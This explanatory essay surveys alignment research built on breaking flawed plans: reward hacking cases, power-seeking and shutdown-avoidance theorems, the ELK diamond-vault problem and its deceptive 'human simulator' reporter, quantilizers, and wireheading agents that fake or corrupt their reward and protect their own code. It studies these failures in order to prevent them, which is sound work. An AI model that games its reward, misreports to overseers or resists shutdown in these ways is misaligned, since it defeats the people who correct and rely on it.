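# Why studying deliberately bad AI alignment plans is useful research, and when it misleads

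## What is a deliberately bad alignment plan?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines AI alignment roughly as the work of making AI systems do what people want, and keep doing it as they become more capable. An alignment plan is a proposal for achieving this. Most people who publish one hope it will work, but researchers also keep writing plans that nobody expects to work, some of them as jokes, working out how they fail, and debating those failures. Understanding why is easier with some background on how AI systems come to have goals and what tends to follow from having one.

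### Rewards and what they miss

Many of these plans concern reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more. At each step the world is in some state, the agent acts, and the world moves to another state with a reward of its own. The rule by which the agent chooses is its policy. If $R(s_t)$ is the reward for the state at step $t$, the policy's value is

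$$V = R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Training searches for a policy that makes $V$ large. Whatever the designers had in mind has to get into $R$, and usually they can't write it down exactly, so they reward something nearby that they can measure.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) recounts cases of what researchers call reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the measure without doing the intended task. One agent was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward was the height of the red brick's top at the moment of release, so it stood the red brick on end and let it fall.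 Even when the reward is sensible, an agent may learn the wrong goal from it. One agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to pursue keys for their own sake, and in places full of keys it ignored the chests.

The tomato and Lego cases illustrate Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking a goal once people optimise for the measure hard enough. Take a call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they close. At first this helps customers too, since staff cut the small talk and look up answers faster. Once those savings run out, the only way to close more calls is to hang up on difficult customers, so the count rises while the service gets worse. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) often found the same pattern in artificial agents, across a wide range of environments and reward functions. Past a critical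 point, further optimisation of an imperfect reward lowered performance on the true one. The same plan can therefore look fine with a weak optimiser and fail with a strong one.

### Why so many goals favour staying switched on

One worry about capable agents applies whatever the details of their reward. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain subgoals, such as gaining resources and staying in operation, improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many different intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Even without a fear of death, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then finish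 the errand.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, turned the intuition into mathematics. They measured the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the value of the best policy that starts from $s$ when the reward function is $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting $R(s)$ excludes the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A state is powerful if an agent there could do well at many different goals.

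A toy case shows where the result comes from. An agent can step into "off", where it stays for good, or into a room with two places, A and B, and settle in either. It cares only about where it ends up. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three places. In two of them "off" gets the 3 and the agent shuts itself down, and in the other four it enters the room. If the room had ten places, the agent would shut itself down in one-eleventh of the possible orders. The theorem generalises this count. Suppose the futures open after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures open after another, and no third action leads into either region. Then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Fewer rearrangements tend to favour shutdown because it is a single state with no exit.

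How much this proves is disputed. *The Veto Variable* (2026) warns that the theorem covers most reward functions, not all, and assumes symmetry, but it still treats power-seeking as established in the settings where proof or measurement is possible today. Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts how people use it. He argues that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them, so counting possible goals reveals little about any particular agent. He also separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve a goal from the claim that the agent will seek power. Money would help him with many things, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things as well.

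That objection seems right. Someone would have to show that training distributes goals roughly as evenly as in the toy case before the theorem could predict how a real system would behave. Still, the theorem gives anyone examining a plan a sensible first question, which is what the agent would gain by staying switched on or by holding more resources than the task requires.

One reason to start from goals rather than a list of possible tricks is that we can sometimes predict that an opponent will succeed without predicting how. *The AI Risk Spectrum* illustrates this with chess. A player whose favourite strategy has beaten all his friends would be unwise to bet his savings on it against Magnus Carlsen. An onlooker can be confident that Carlsen will win without being able to name a single move he will make. Similarly, a plan's author can take little comfort from nobody in the room having thought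 of a way around it.

### A plan that is bad on purpose

People write plans that fail for reasons like these with quite different intentions. The difference matters because refuting a plan meant as a joke does not show that anyone's serious proposal fails.

Satire is the clearest example of a deliberately bad plan. *Plan 'Straya*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss alignment, is written as a draft strategy paper, with an executive summary, a comparison table and a formal appendix. In Phase 1, someone removes all the corrupt politicians from Australia's governments. Phase 2 is a nuclear war between the major powers that kills about 7.9 billion people. The planners blame the war on a misaligned AI. In Phase 3, the surviving Australians, having learned from the experience, build an aligned superintelligence.

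Some of the jokes have technical content. To find the corrupt politicians, the planners would have to define "not corrupt", build a classifier with tolerable error rates, and act on its verdicts under uncertainty. That is already an alignment problem, as the post notes before leaving it to future work. The Australian phrase "she'll be right" becomes a rule under which an agent carries on as before until the evidence of catastrophe is overwhelming, and then makes the smallest correction it can. This parodies corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction or shutdown from the people responsible for it. A real design also has to settle how much evidence a correction needs. The appendix gives "We assume the result" as the full proof of a theorem that a large enough set of lessons learned yields an aligned superintelligence.

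That proof is the whole post in miniature. Its serious claim is that most alignment proposals contain a step which, to a reader who squints, amounts to "and then something sufficiently good happens". In Plan 'Straya the something is that nearly everyone dies and the Australians work it out. The post's candidate for a respectable equivalent is the hope that researchers will solve interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, before progress in capabilities makes it irrelevant. The word "most" rests on no survey of proposals, only on that example and a table of gibes at three organisations. As a test to run on a plan, though, it is a good one: find the sentence where things turn out well, and ask what makes them do so. (Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), in *Cat-Belling Problems*, makes much the same demand in earnest.)

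The post also admits that writing satirical alignment plans is more entertaining than alignment research, takes less mathematical ability, and more easily supplies a warm feeling of intellectual superiority. In a comment, william the kiwi explained that Plan 'Straya was satire meant to draw attention to an absurd situation, and added that no plan "strictly dominates" it. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because a strictly dominant plan would have to do better in every possible future. One possible future in which everyone dies under the rival plan, but Australia would have survived under Plan 'Straya, is enough to rule that rival out.

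### Teaching examples, caricatures and earnest attempts

Teaching examples are deliberately simple so that each isolates one mistake. The best known is the paperclip maximiser, which *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses to introduce the alignment problem to lawyers. An AI whose only goal is to produce paperclips, and which gives no priority to human life, ends up without malice turning everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips or machines for making them. In a grimmer example from Russell, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives tumours to every living person, because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

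Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model available, and it refused and gave the correct moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that advanced systems need not receive their goals as bare formulas in the way the example assumes. This is a fair point, and it makes the example look dated. Still, a chatbot's answer to an imaginary dilemma is weak evidence of how a system behaves after long training on a faulty reward, which is the situation Russell had in mind.

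Other teaching examples look more like plans. A beginner might suggest watching the agent during training and penalising it whenever it seeks power. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, power-seeking often leads to results that earn reward, so the training may end up rewarding the agent for seeking power discreetly, or where nobody is looking closely. The plan's failure is instructive because it shows the gap between the behaviour people can see and the behaviour they want.

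Caricatures are harder to handle because they target views that people actually hold. A strawman plan is either weak by design or a weakened version of a real proposal. In *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, a short story on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a character explains that the way to learn to control slaves stronger than oneself is to clone the present ones a million times, give the clones super-strength and then experiment, perhaps by appointing some of them as overseers to report the disobedient. The target is the view that developers can only learn to control powerful AI once they have it. The parody is effective, but its slaves go from weak to overwhelmingly strong in one step, and a defender of the real view could reply that developers would increase the AI's power gradually and test it at each stage. A short summary can also distort a plan, even without any intent to mock. On the Effective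 Altruism Forum, Rob Bensinger reported that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares disagreed with OpenAI's published approach to alignment, which the post summarized as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI". In the same post, they praised OpenAI for having a plan and saying what it was, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same.

The remaining group is the largest and consists of plans that were proposed sincerely. One is boxing, which limits an AI's physical and informational contact with the world. Another is the oracle, an AI that only answers questions, which *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* introduces as a solution people often put forward. Critics later found serious flaws in both, but researchers still work on related ideas. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero, describes a relative of the oracle,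 a predictor trained with the aim of giving it no stake in the outcomes it predicts. The paper distinguishes this from earlier attempts to contain a finished superintelligence. Companies are even working on "just switch it off", the first thing most newcomers suggest. Axios (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, reported that they were building these switches and that researchers did not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

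Some sincere plans are merely unfinished. The person who opened LessWrong's *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread* had more ideas than time to think them through, and hoped someone else might pursue any that had merit.

Wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to measure, often comes up in the same discussions. It is a failure rather than a plan, but one contributor to the half-baked thread tried to turn it into a plan by making the reward signal as easy as possible to seize, so that an AI inclined to wirehead would have less reason to act on the physical world.

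### Plans that burn the answer

A limiting case takes one feature of a plan to its extreme. Thorstad built one to attack the power-seeking theorem. He replaces the single "off" state with a large closed network of states, called Dreamland, where the agent can wander forever but do only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions favour entering it, by the theorem's own method of counting states. Perhaps agents really would enter, in which case the danger is easy to remove. Or perhaps a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them equally, in which case counting states was also a poor guide to its attitude to the off switch. Dreamland is absurd as a safety measure, but it is a rather good way to find out what an argument depends on.

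Applying the same approach to safety produces a plan that is safe because it destroys the AI or its output before anyone can use it. This can be called an incinerator plan, a descriptive label with no settled origin. In the purest version, a machine, however intelligent, writes an answer that is burned before anyone reads it.

A sincere design comes close to this. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a "counterfactual" oracle whose answer, with some small probability, nobody ever sees. The oracle can earn reward only on those occasions, when an automated system scores its answer, so it has nothing to gain from manipulating readers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) uses the term "erasure event" for the hidden answer. The oracle is useful because people read its answers the rest of the time. If the probability of hiding the answer were raised to one, the oracle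 could not manipulate anyone, but it would also be useless, because nobody would ever read its answers.

Nobody has to build that machine to know it is worthless, just as nobody has to fight the war in Plan 'Straya to know the plan would fail. The question is what researchers can still learn from a plan they already know would fail.

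## How does breaking a plan produce knowledge?

People in computer security were learning from failed designs long before anyone did so with AI. In *The Security Mindset*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008) recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held a card for ordering the ants by post. The friend was surprised that the company would post ants, but Schneier was more interested that it would send them to anybody he named. He argues that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail.

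Several readers replied that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another commenter, Pat Cahalan, gave the good answer that engineers mostly examine failures nobody intends, such as a flood under the foundations or lightning on a power line, whereas security people examine failures that somebody causes on purpose.

Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* gives a numerical example of how random testing can miss flaws that an attacker finds. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about $2^{8000}$, or roughly $10^{2400}$, possible inputs, and $10^{100}$ of them make it misbehave. A random input then has about a $10^{-2300}$ chance of being a bad one, so someone could try a billion random inputs a second until the end of the universe and never hit one. An attacker who understands the program may still find one, because they don't choose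 inputs at random. Yudkowsky adds that the search matters more than the attacker's hostility. The comparison therefore applies to AI, since a system that searches hard for high-scoring actions can reach the rare bad ones without any malice.

### Show me what you've broken

Designers are poor judges of their own work. Schneier observes in *Schneier's Law* that anyone, however clueless, can invent a cipher they can't break themselves. Designers go wrong when they take this as evidence that nobody else can break it. When a stranger vouches for a new security system, Schneier wants to know which systems that person has broken.

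Schneier's *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* describes a client with no cryptographic training who badly wanted to design his own encryption algorithm. Schneier's company broke it in a day. The client fixed it and sent it back, and they broke the new version in two days. That may be progress, but fixing a flaw that an expert has pointed out is far from understanding why the flaw was there.

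Arbital's *Show me what you've broken*, a page on a site where Yudkowsky and others explained alignment, applies the same demand to AI. Anyone who wants to demonstrate competence in alignment theory should start by exposing flaws in existing proposals, not by solving the whole problem. A companion page, *AI safety mindset*, criticizes people who propose to control AIs by setting several against each other. Unless prompted, these people don't work through how the AIs might defeat the scheme and just imagine them giving up.

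One commenter on Arbital doubted the comparison between ciphers and alignment plans. The commenter argued that "we couldn't break it" is usually the best result anyone can hope for with ciphers, but that people can often say much more in the rest of cryptography and in alignment. The objection is reasonable, since a proof that a plan is safe under stated conditions would be better than a list of experts who failed to break it.

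### Removing an assumption

Yudkowsky divides security mindset into two parts. The easier part, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking them one by one. The harder part is explaining why nothing will go wrong with a system, using as few assumptions as possible.

His example of a file of users' passwords shows the whole method of learning from a break. The first step is to state the plan, which is to keep the passwords in a specially protected file, and to list what it assumes, namely that the protective code works. The next is to look for a counterexample, a possible case (even an unlikely one) in which those assumptions hold and the outcome is still bad. Here, an attacker might read the disk by a route that bypasses the protective code. The last step is to find the assumption at fault. In this case, nobody had written down the assumption that the computer can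 safely hold something from which it can recover the passwords.

The last step is to ask which other plans share that assumption. Encrypting the file does, because the computer has to keep the key somewhere, and so does a scheme with seven keys in seven hiding places. A single counterexample therefore disposes of a whole family of plans. It also points to a better one. The computer can store a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that it can check a guess against but can't turn back into the password. Then a thief who reads the file still can't log in with what it contains. (None of this helps a user whose password is "password".)

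Yudkowsky once had a similar argument about AI. He had suggested measuring how fast a growing system improved, in case it made a breakthrough overnight with nobody watching. The other person thought such fast improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should have to guess. The system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, so that the design is safe whether the improvement takes a month or a millisecond. That plan still assumes the measurement works, and I would attack that assumption next.

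### Why one failure story is enough

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, built a research programme on this kind of attack. In *My research methodology*, he says he wants to avoid AI that strategically deceives him and resists correction. Most ways of preventing this depend on facts researchers don't have, such as what neural networks will learn and how this will change as they grow. He wants a method that works whatever those facts turn out to be.

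He therefore alternates between thinking of an algorithm and thinking of a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. One such story is enough for him to reject or at least change the algorithm. He also rejects anything uncompetitive, meaning too costly or too limited to replace the unsafe system people would otherwise build. Without that condition, an incinerator plan would easily pass.

Finding one coherent sequence of events in which an algorithm fails takes much less work than fully predicting how it will behave in practice, which might require years of experiments, some on systems that don't exist yet. The failure story can also be set in a very simple world, because a method meant to work everywhere has to work there too.

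Christiano guessed that he had a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which he couldn't think of a plausible failure story. He said his optimism came largely from a "soup" of intuitions, so the figure is better evidence of why he thought the work worth doing than of how hard alignment is. He also expected a failed search to be useful, because it would probably turn up simple situations in which misalignment looks unavoidable. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only experiments would matter.

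The failure stories also have to survive scrutiny. One of them concerns imitative generalization, a proposal to search for models of the world that people can understand and use to make good predictions. In this story, the best model describes everything as atoms and predicts the data by reading the bits directly from a simulated computer, so nothing in the training pushes it to explain how the atoms relate to anything people care about.

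Then he noticed that the story was impossible, because the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself in full detail. But a weaker version of the story still worked. The model doesn't have to represent individual atoms, only to use concepts so alien that people can't connect them with their own. Checking the story had taught him that the problem came from the alien concepts and didn't depend on atomic detail.

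### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a long report on a single problem, is the best example of the method. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault's machinery. The AI's main component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the actions that lead to footage they like.

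Some of those sequences will be too complicated for people to follow. Suppose one of them lets a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera showing it still in place. The predictor must have represented the screen somehow, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the term "latent knowledge" for information that the model uses but people can't see in its output.

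"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for a way to find out what a predictor knows by training a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious plan is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people know the right answer, and hope it keeps answering honestly in hard ones.

Here is how that could fail. Training might produce a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms and reports what is there. It might instead produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. Write $z_i$ for the predictor's internal state in case $i$, $q_i$ for the question and $a_i$ for the answer a person supplied. Training looks for a reporter $r$ with a low loss, or average error:

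$$L(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(r(q_i, z_i),\, a_i\big)$$

In the easy cases, what a person would believe is true, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, however many easy cases are added. If someone labels a case wrongly, the simulator reproduces the error and scores better than the honest translator. The two reporters disagree only when the footage would fool a person, and people can't label those cases reliably.

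*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says it isn't obvious whether training would produce the simulator or the good reporter, and that this uncertainty is bad enough for its purposes. It describes its method as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who describes a case where it could go wrong. The builder can reply that the case is impossible or that training would still find the good reporter. To win, the breaker has to show that the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and knows better. This requirement avoids arguments about borderline cases or the nature of knowledge.

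*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses very simple test cases. Both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, which no real neural network or person would match exactly. The paper argues that a training method good enough for more complicated minds should also work in this simple case. I think that is a fair reason to start with simple cases, but they don't show how often real training would go wrong.

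### Three repairs and what broke them

One repair is to get better data by having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the true answers. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a human could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, checks those and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gets the answer wrong, so training should penalise it.

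The breaker responds with a better simulator that checks for every flaw a human could have thought of. It finds flaw 9 and does as well as the translator on the training data. But the AI might later exploit a fact about transistors that no human knows, and the simulator would then report that nothing was wrong. The repair extended the limit of human understanding, but the reporter's answers still depended on that limit.

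Perhaps, then, the builder should stop trying to separate the reporters by their answers and look at how they work. A translator needs to specify only how each human concept appears in the predictor, while a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. The translator sounds simpler, so the builder adds a penalty for complexity, $C(r)$, and trains the reporter to minimise

$$L(r) + \lambda\, C(r)$$

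where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When two reporters have the same loss, the simpler one wins.

Making the predictor bigger can break this plan. The simulator doesn't become more complex, because its model of the human stays the same size. But translation can keep getting harder as the predictor moves from solid objects to molecules, then atoms, then fields, and the translator has to work out from these how many people are in the room. At some point the simulator becomes simpler than the translator. The paper doesn't specify a particular complexity penalty, on the view that essentially all of them have this weakness. They all rest on the assumption that it takes less machinery to give an honest answer than a convincing one.

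A cleverer repair uses the order of the predictor's computation. If the predictor computes events in roughly the order they happen, it will represent the theft before it finishes predicting the footage. The translator can answer as soon as the theft is represented, but the simulator can't answer until the footage has been predicted. So the builder penalises reporters that rely on the later stages of the computation.

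Suppose a careful robber starts by tampering with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The tampering settles what people will believe before it is certain whether he will take the diamond. A reporter that stops at this point and answers that the diamond is safe has used less of the computation than an honest one. I find this the most instructive of the three breaks because it overturns the almost commonsense assumption that a fact must come before the belief about it.

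*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers limiting the reporter's computing time, which might favour a translator that could reuse the predictor's work. It raises objections to this idea but leaves it open, because a clever choice of training data might overcome them. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the problem has a solution that works in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

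Sometimes arithmetic is enough to show how a plan could fail. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers a test that flags a situation as suspicious if a short series of actions would reveal tampering. Suppose that when an AI spends $10N + 100$ steps on tampering, exposing it takes $N$ steps. After 200 steps of tampering, exposure takes only 10, and the test works. After 3,100 steps, exposure takes 300, which might be longer than it takes to fake evidence of tampering that never happened. The most thoroughly corrupted situation can therefore look the least suspicious. Christiano wrote there that he was claiming only that such failures were possible, and that estimating their probability was a separate task.

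### A contest with 197 entries

In January and February 2022 the centre offered prizes to anyone who could do better. The first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. The contest had received 197 proposals by the end. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

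A proposal could win a prize by getting past all the counterexamples the centre had published, even if the judges could break it with a new one. Sam Marks, for instance, won with a proposal to penalise reporters whose answers change sharply when the world has barely changed. For example, a thief might put a false screen in front of the camera, a little faster at each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. An honest reporter's answers stay much the same, while a human simulator, which had reported the first nine thefts, suddenly reports that the diamond is safe.

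The idea needs a way to measure how close two worlds are, and the natural choice is to compare the predictor's internal states. This can fail if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, because adding "not" barely changes a sentence but completely changes the world it describes. An honest translator's answers would then also differ sharply between similar internal states, perhaps more than the simulator's.

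The judges sorted about 90% of the entries (some 177) into sixteen families according to the counterexamples that broke them. Some counterexamples defeated more than one idea. Several entrants hoped to detect a human simulator by checking whether it was easy to adapt for predicting human behaviour. Others wanted to penalise a reporter that was easy to adapt to many different predictors. Both ideas fail against a simulator whose workings are scrambled enough to resist adaptation.

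The centre said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge, and that most explored approaches it had already considered. This is good evidence that counterexamples can save work, since the same few objections dealt with well over a hundred attempts. It is weaker evidence that people had run out of ideas, because the entrants had a few weeks and were responding to the same report, which made some convergence likely. The judges also acknowledged that many of their decisions were fuzzy.

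Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines another approach, which is to find the normal reason the diamond appears on camera in cases without tampering, then check whether the same reason applies in a new case. If the picture has some other cause, that is treated as a warning. A system might do this without translating everything it knows into human terms, the step that had caused so much trouble, but someone would still have to specify what counts as the same reason.

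### Builders and breakers on the same side

The researcher Abram Demski thinks it is more useful to see the game as cooperative. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he describes two people mapping the same territory. The builder is responsible for not missing a plan that would work, and the breaker for not accepting one that wouldn't.

Because the aim is to understand the problem better, the breaker should look for a counterexample that rules out as many similar plans as possible, not just any flaw. Demski's main example applies to any attempt to teach an AI through feedback. Feedback consistent with the goal the trainers intended is also consistent with the goal of getting good feedback, and an agent with the second goal may manipulate the process. The human simulator and wireheading are both cases of this. Demski thinks a fussy technical objection can therefore be good news for the builder,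 since a breaker who saw a deeper problem should have raised it.

He also allows for probabilities, which Christiano's version leaves out. A builder may argue only that a plan will probably work, and then a far-fetched counterexample counts for less, unless it suggests many others like it. (Alex Turner objected in the comments that the game still tempts people to abandon promising ideas over speculative dangers that experiments could settle.)

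For Demski, the builder aims for an argument that leads from a few assumptions, each as plausible as possible, to a meaningful guarantee of safety. His favourite example is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as an alternative to agents that maximise. Goodhart's law breaks the plan of maximising a measure of success, because the plan assumes that the measure can still be trusted at its extremes.

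A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, $\gamma$, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each of them. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ and picks from those at random, in proportion to $\gamma$. Because it discards all but a fraction $q$ of the probability, no action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was:

$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}$$

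Let $c(a)$ be the harm an action does, with zero as the minimum. Multiply both sides by $c(a)$ and add up over all the actions, and a limit on the expected harm follows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

An agent that picks from the top 10% of actions can do at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% at most a hundred times. Suppose a person doing the job would cause a disaster once in a million tries. The 1% quantilizer would cause one at most once in 10,000 tries, even if every disastrous action had a high score. A maximiser has no such limit, because if the highest-scoring action is a disaster, it will take it every time. Demski likes that the argument assumes so little about what a disaster is. Nobody has to list the disasters in advance, which matters because an incomplete list was the original problem.

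The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason to worry is that a risk of one in 10,000, taken 10,000 times, allows about one disaster on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trustworthy distribution would come from. It also warns that adjusting $q$ to make selection stricter is tempting because performance seems to improve, but the risk rises until the system fails, possibly without warning.

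The same work points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too. MIRI responded to a similar worry by suggesting that handing the job to a maximiser might be very unlikely under the base distribution, so the agent would rarely do it. This depends on where the distribution comes from. If it reflects what engineers do, building maximisers may be fairly common in it.

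More recent theory supports the basic idea of holding back. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy for what people want will cause a catastrophe unless people have given it an astronomical amount of information about their true goals. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a little information can be useful, because some proxy exists that would lead the agent to do better than people do now. Designers would still have to find that proxy and know how far they could safely let the agent optimise it.

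## What did the agent that seizes its own reward teach?

An agent that maximises a measure can look for cases the measure gets wrong, or it can wirehead, which means tampering with the measuring device itself. The word comes from experiments in the 1950s, when the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and the rats repeatedly pressed a lever to switch on the current. In his 2013 survey, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy asked what the equivalent would be for a machine. He concluded that nobody had solved the problem for capable self-improving machines, although many people expected such machines to leave their reward alone.

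One of the most natural alignment plans is to build a capable learner, reward it when it does what we want, and let it work out how to get more reward. People proposed this plan in earnest, but wireheading, where the agent seizes its own reward, breaks it. Hardly anyone has proposed wireheading itself as a plan.

### A box that fakes the reward

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives four imaginary agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its observations before receiving them. The agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward maximiser that considers every computable world consistent with what it has seen. No computer could run AIXI, but the ideal is useful because an agent's failures can't be blamed on a lack of intelligence.

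The agents differ in what they value. One values reward, and it programs the box to show the maximum reward for ever. Another has a goal defined by its observations, so it has the box display the observations that count as success whenever this is quicker than succeeding. An agent that values correct predictions makes the box produce something so monotonous that it can't guess wrong. Only the agent that values knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from a show it wrote itself. (It would make a poor assistant, since it is curious about everything and has no particular interest in anybody's task.)

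Ring and Orseau's argument about the reward agent is easy to follow with numbers. Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and honest cleaning earns 0.6 on average. The robot suspects that it could fake a reading of 1, and it gives this a probability $p$ of working. Trying the box is then worth at least $p$ per step. For cleaning, they use a deliberately generous figure: 0.6 if the box exists and the full 1 if it doesn't. Cleaning is therefore worth at most

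$$0.6p + (1-p) = 1 - 0.4p$$

When $p$ is 0.5, the box might be worth only 0.5 and cleaning as much as 0.8, so the robot may carry on cleaning. When $p$ is 0.8, the box is worth at least 0.8 and cleaning at most 0.68. If $\bar r$ is the average honest reward, the robot switches to the box no later than when

$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r} = \frac{1}{1.4} \approx 0.71$$

Giving the robot more reward for honest work only delays this. If that reward is 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91, and it reaches 1 only if honest work brings the maximum reward.

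If the robot instead values the state of the room, it uses its model of the world to predict that state and scores the predicted room rather than the predicted reading. Cleaning leads to a room worth 0.6. The box leads to a dirty room worth 0, and its reading of 1 no longer affects the score. Cleaning wins whatever the value of $p$, because even a box that works perfectly leaves the room dirty and the robot misinformed about it.

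This is an improvement, but the designers still have to define "clean" in terms of the robot's model. If they define it by what the camera shows, a photograph of a clean room held in front of the lens satisfies the definition. The problem is now in the model instead of the reward, and it is the same problem as the diamond in the vault.

Ring and Orseau also considered what happens when the world can alter the agent's code. A reward agent with a working box has almost nothing left to gain from the world, but the world might still replace it with a program that doesn't set the box to 1. In a simplified case with only two possible programs, they argue, but do not prove, that the best reward agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its own code. This gives reason to doubt that a wireheaded machine would be as passive and harmless as an addict in a stupor. Unlike a human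 addict, the agent keeps its full ability to reason, and it can use that ability to protect its code.

### When the reward can be wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treated wireheading as one case of a more general problem. In their model, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, and the agent sees

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

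where $C_s$ describes how that state corrupts the reward. In an honest state, $C_s$ changes nothing. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Another really happened: an agent playing a boat-racing game went round and round a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race.

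However clever an agent is, it can't work out its true reward if any reward it sees might be corrupt. The robot in the shower, for example, can't tell whether the false reward is the one it gets in the shower or the one it gets for baking cakes. Every world has a mirror image in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the agent sees the same numbers. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. So every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

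That result is unsurprising, since it allows any kind of corruption. The next is more troubling, because Everitt and colleagues made the problem much easier by letting the agent move about freely, making good states plentiful and keeping almost all the rewards accurate. Even an agent that tries to maximise the *true* reward, and treats the reward it observes only as evidence, can still do badly. In a world with 100 risky states, two of them corrupt, it can lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step in the worst case because it has no way of finding out which states are corrupt.

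The difficulty arises because, in ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. Suppose the robot's owners assign tampering a reward of 0. Once the robot has tampered, it receives 1 whatever they send. As Demski notes in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the agent can never have an experience that contradicts the idea that its goal is whatever number the reward circuit puts out. The owners can punish failed attempts, but that is equally good training in how to tamper successfully.

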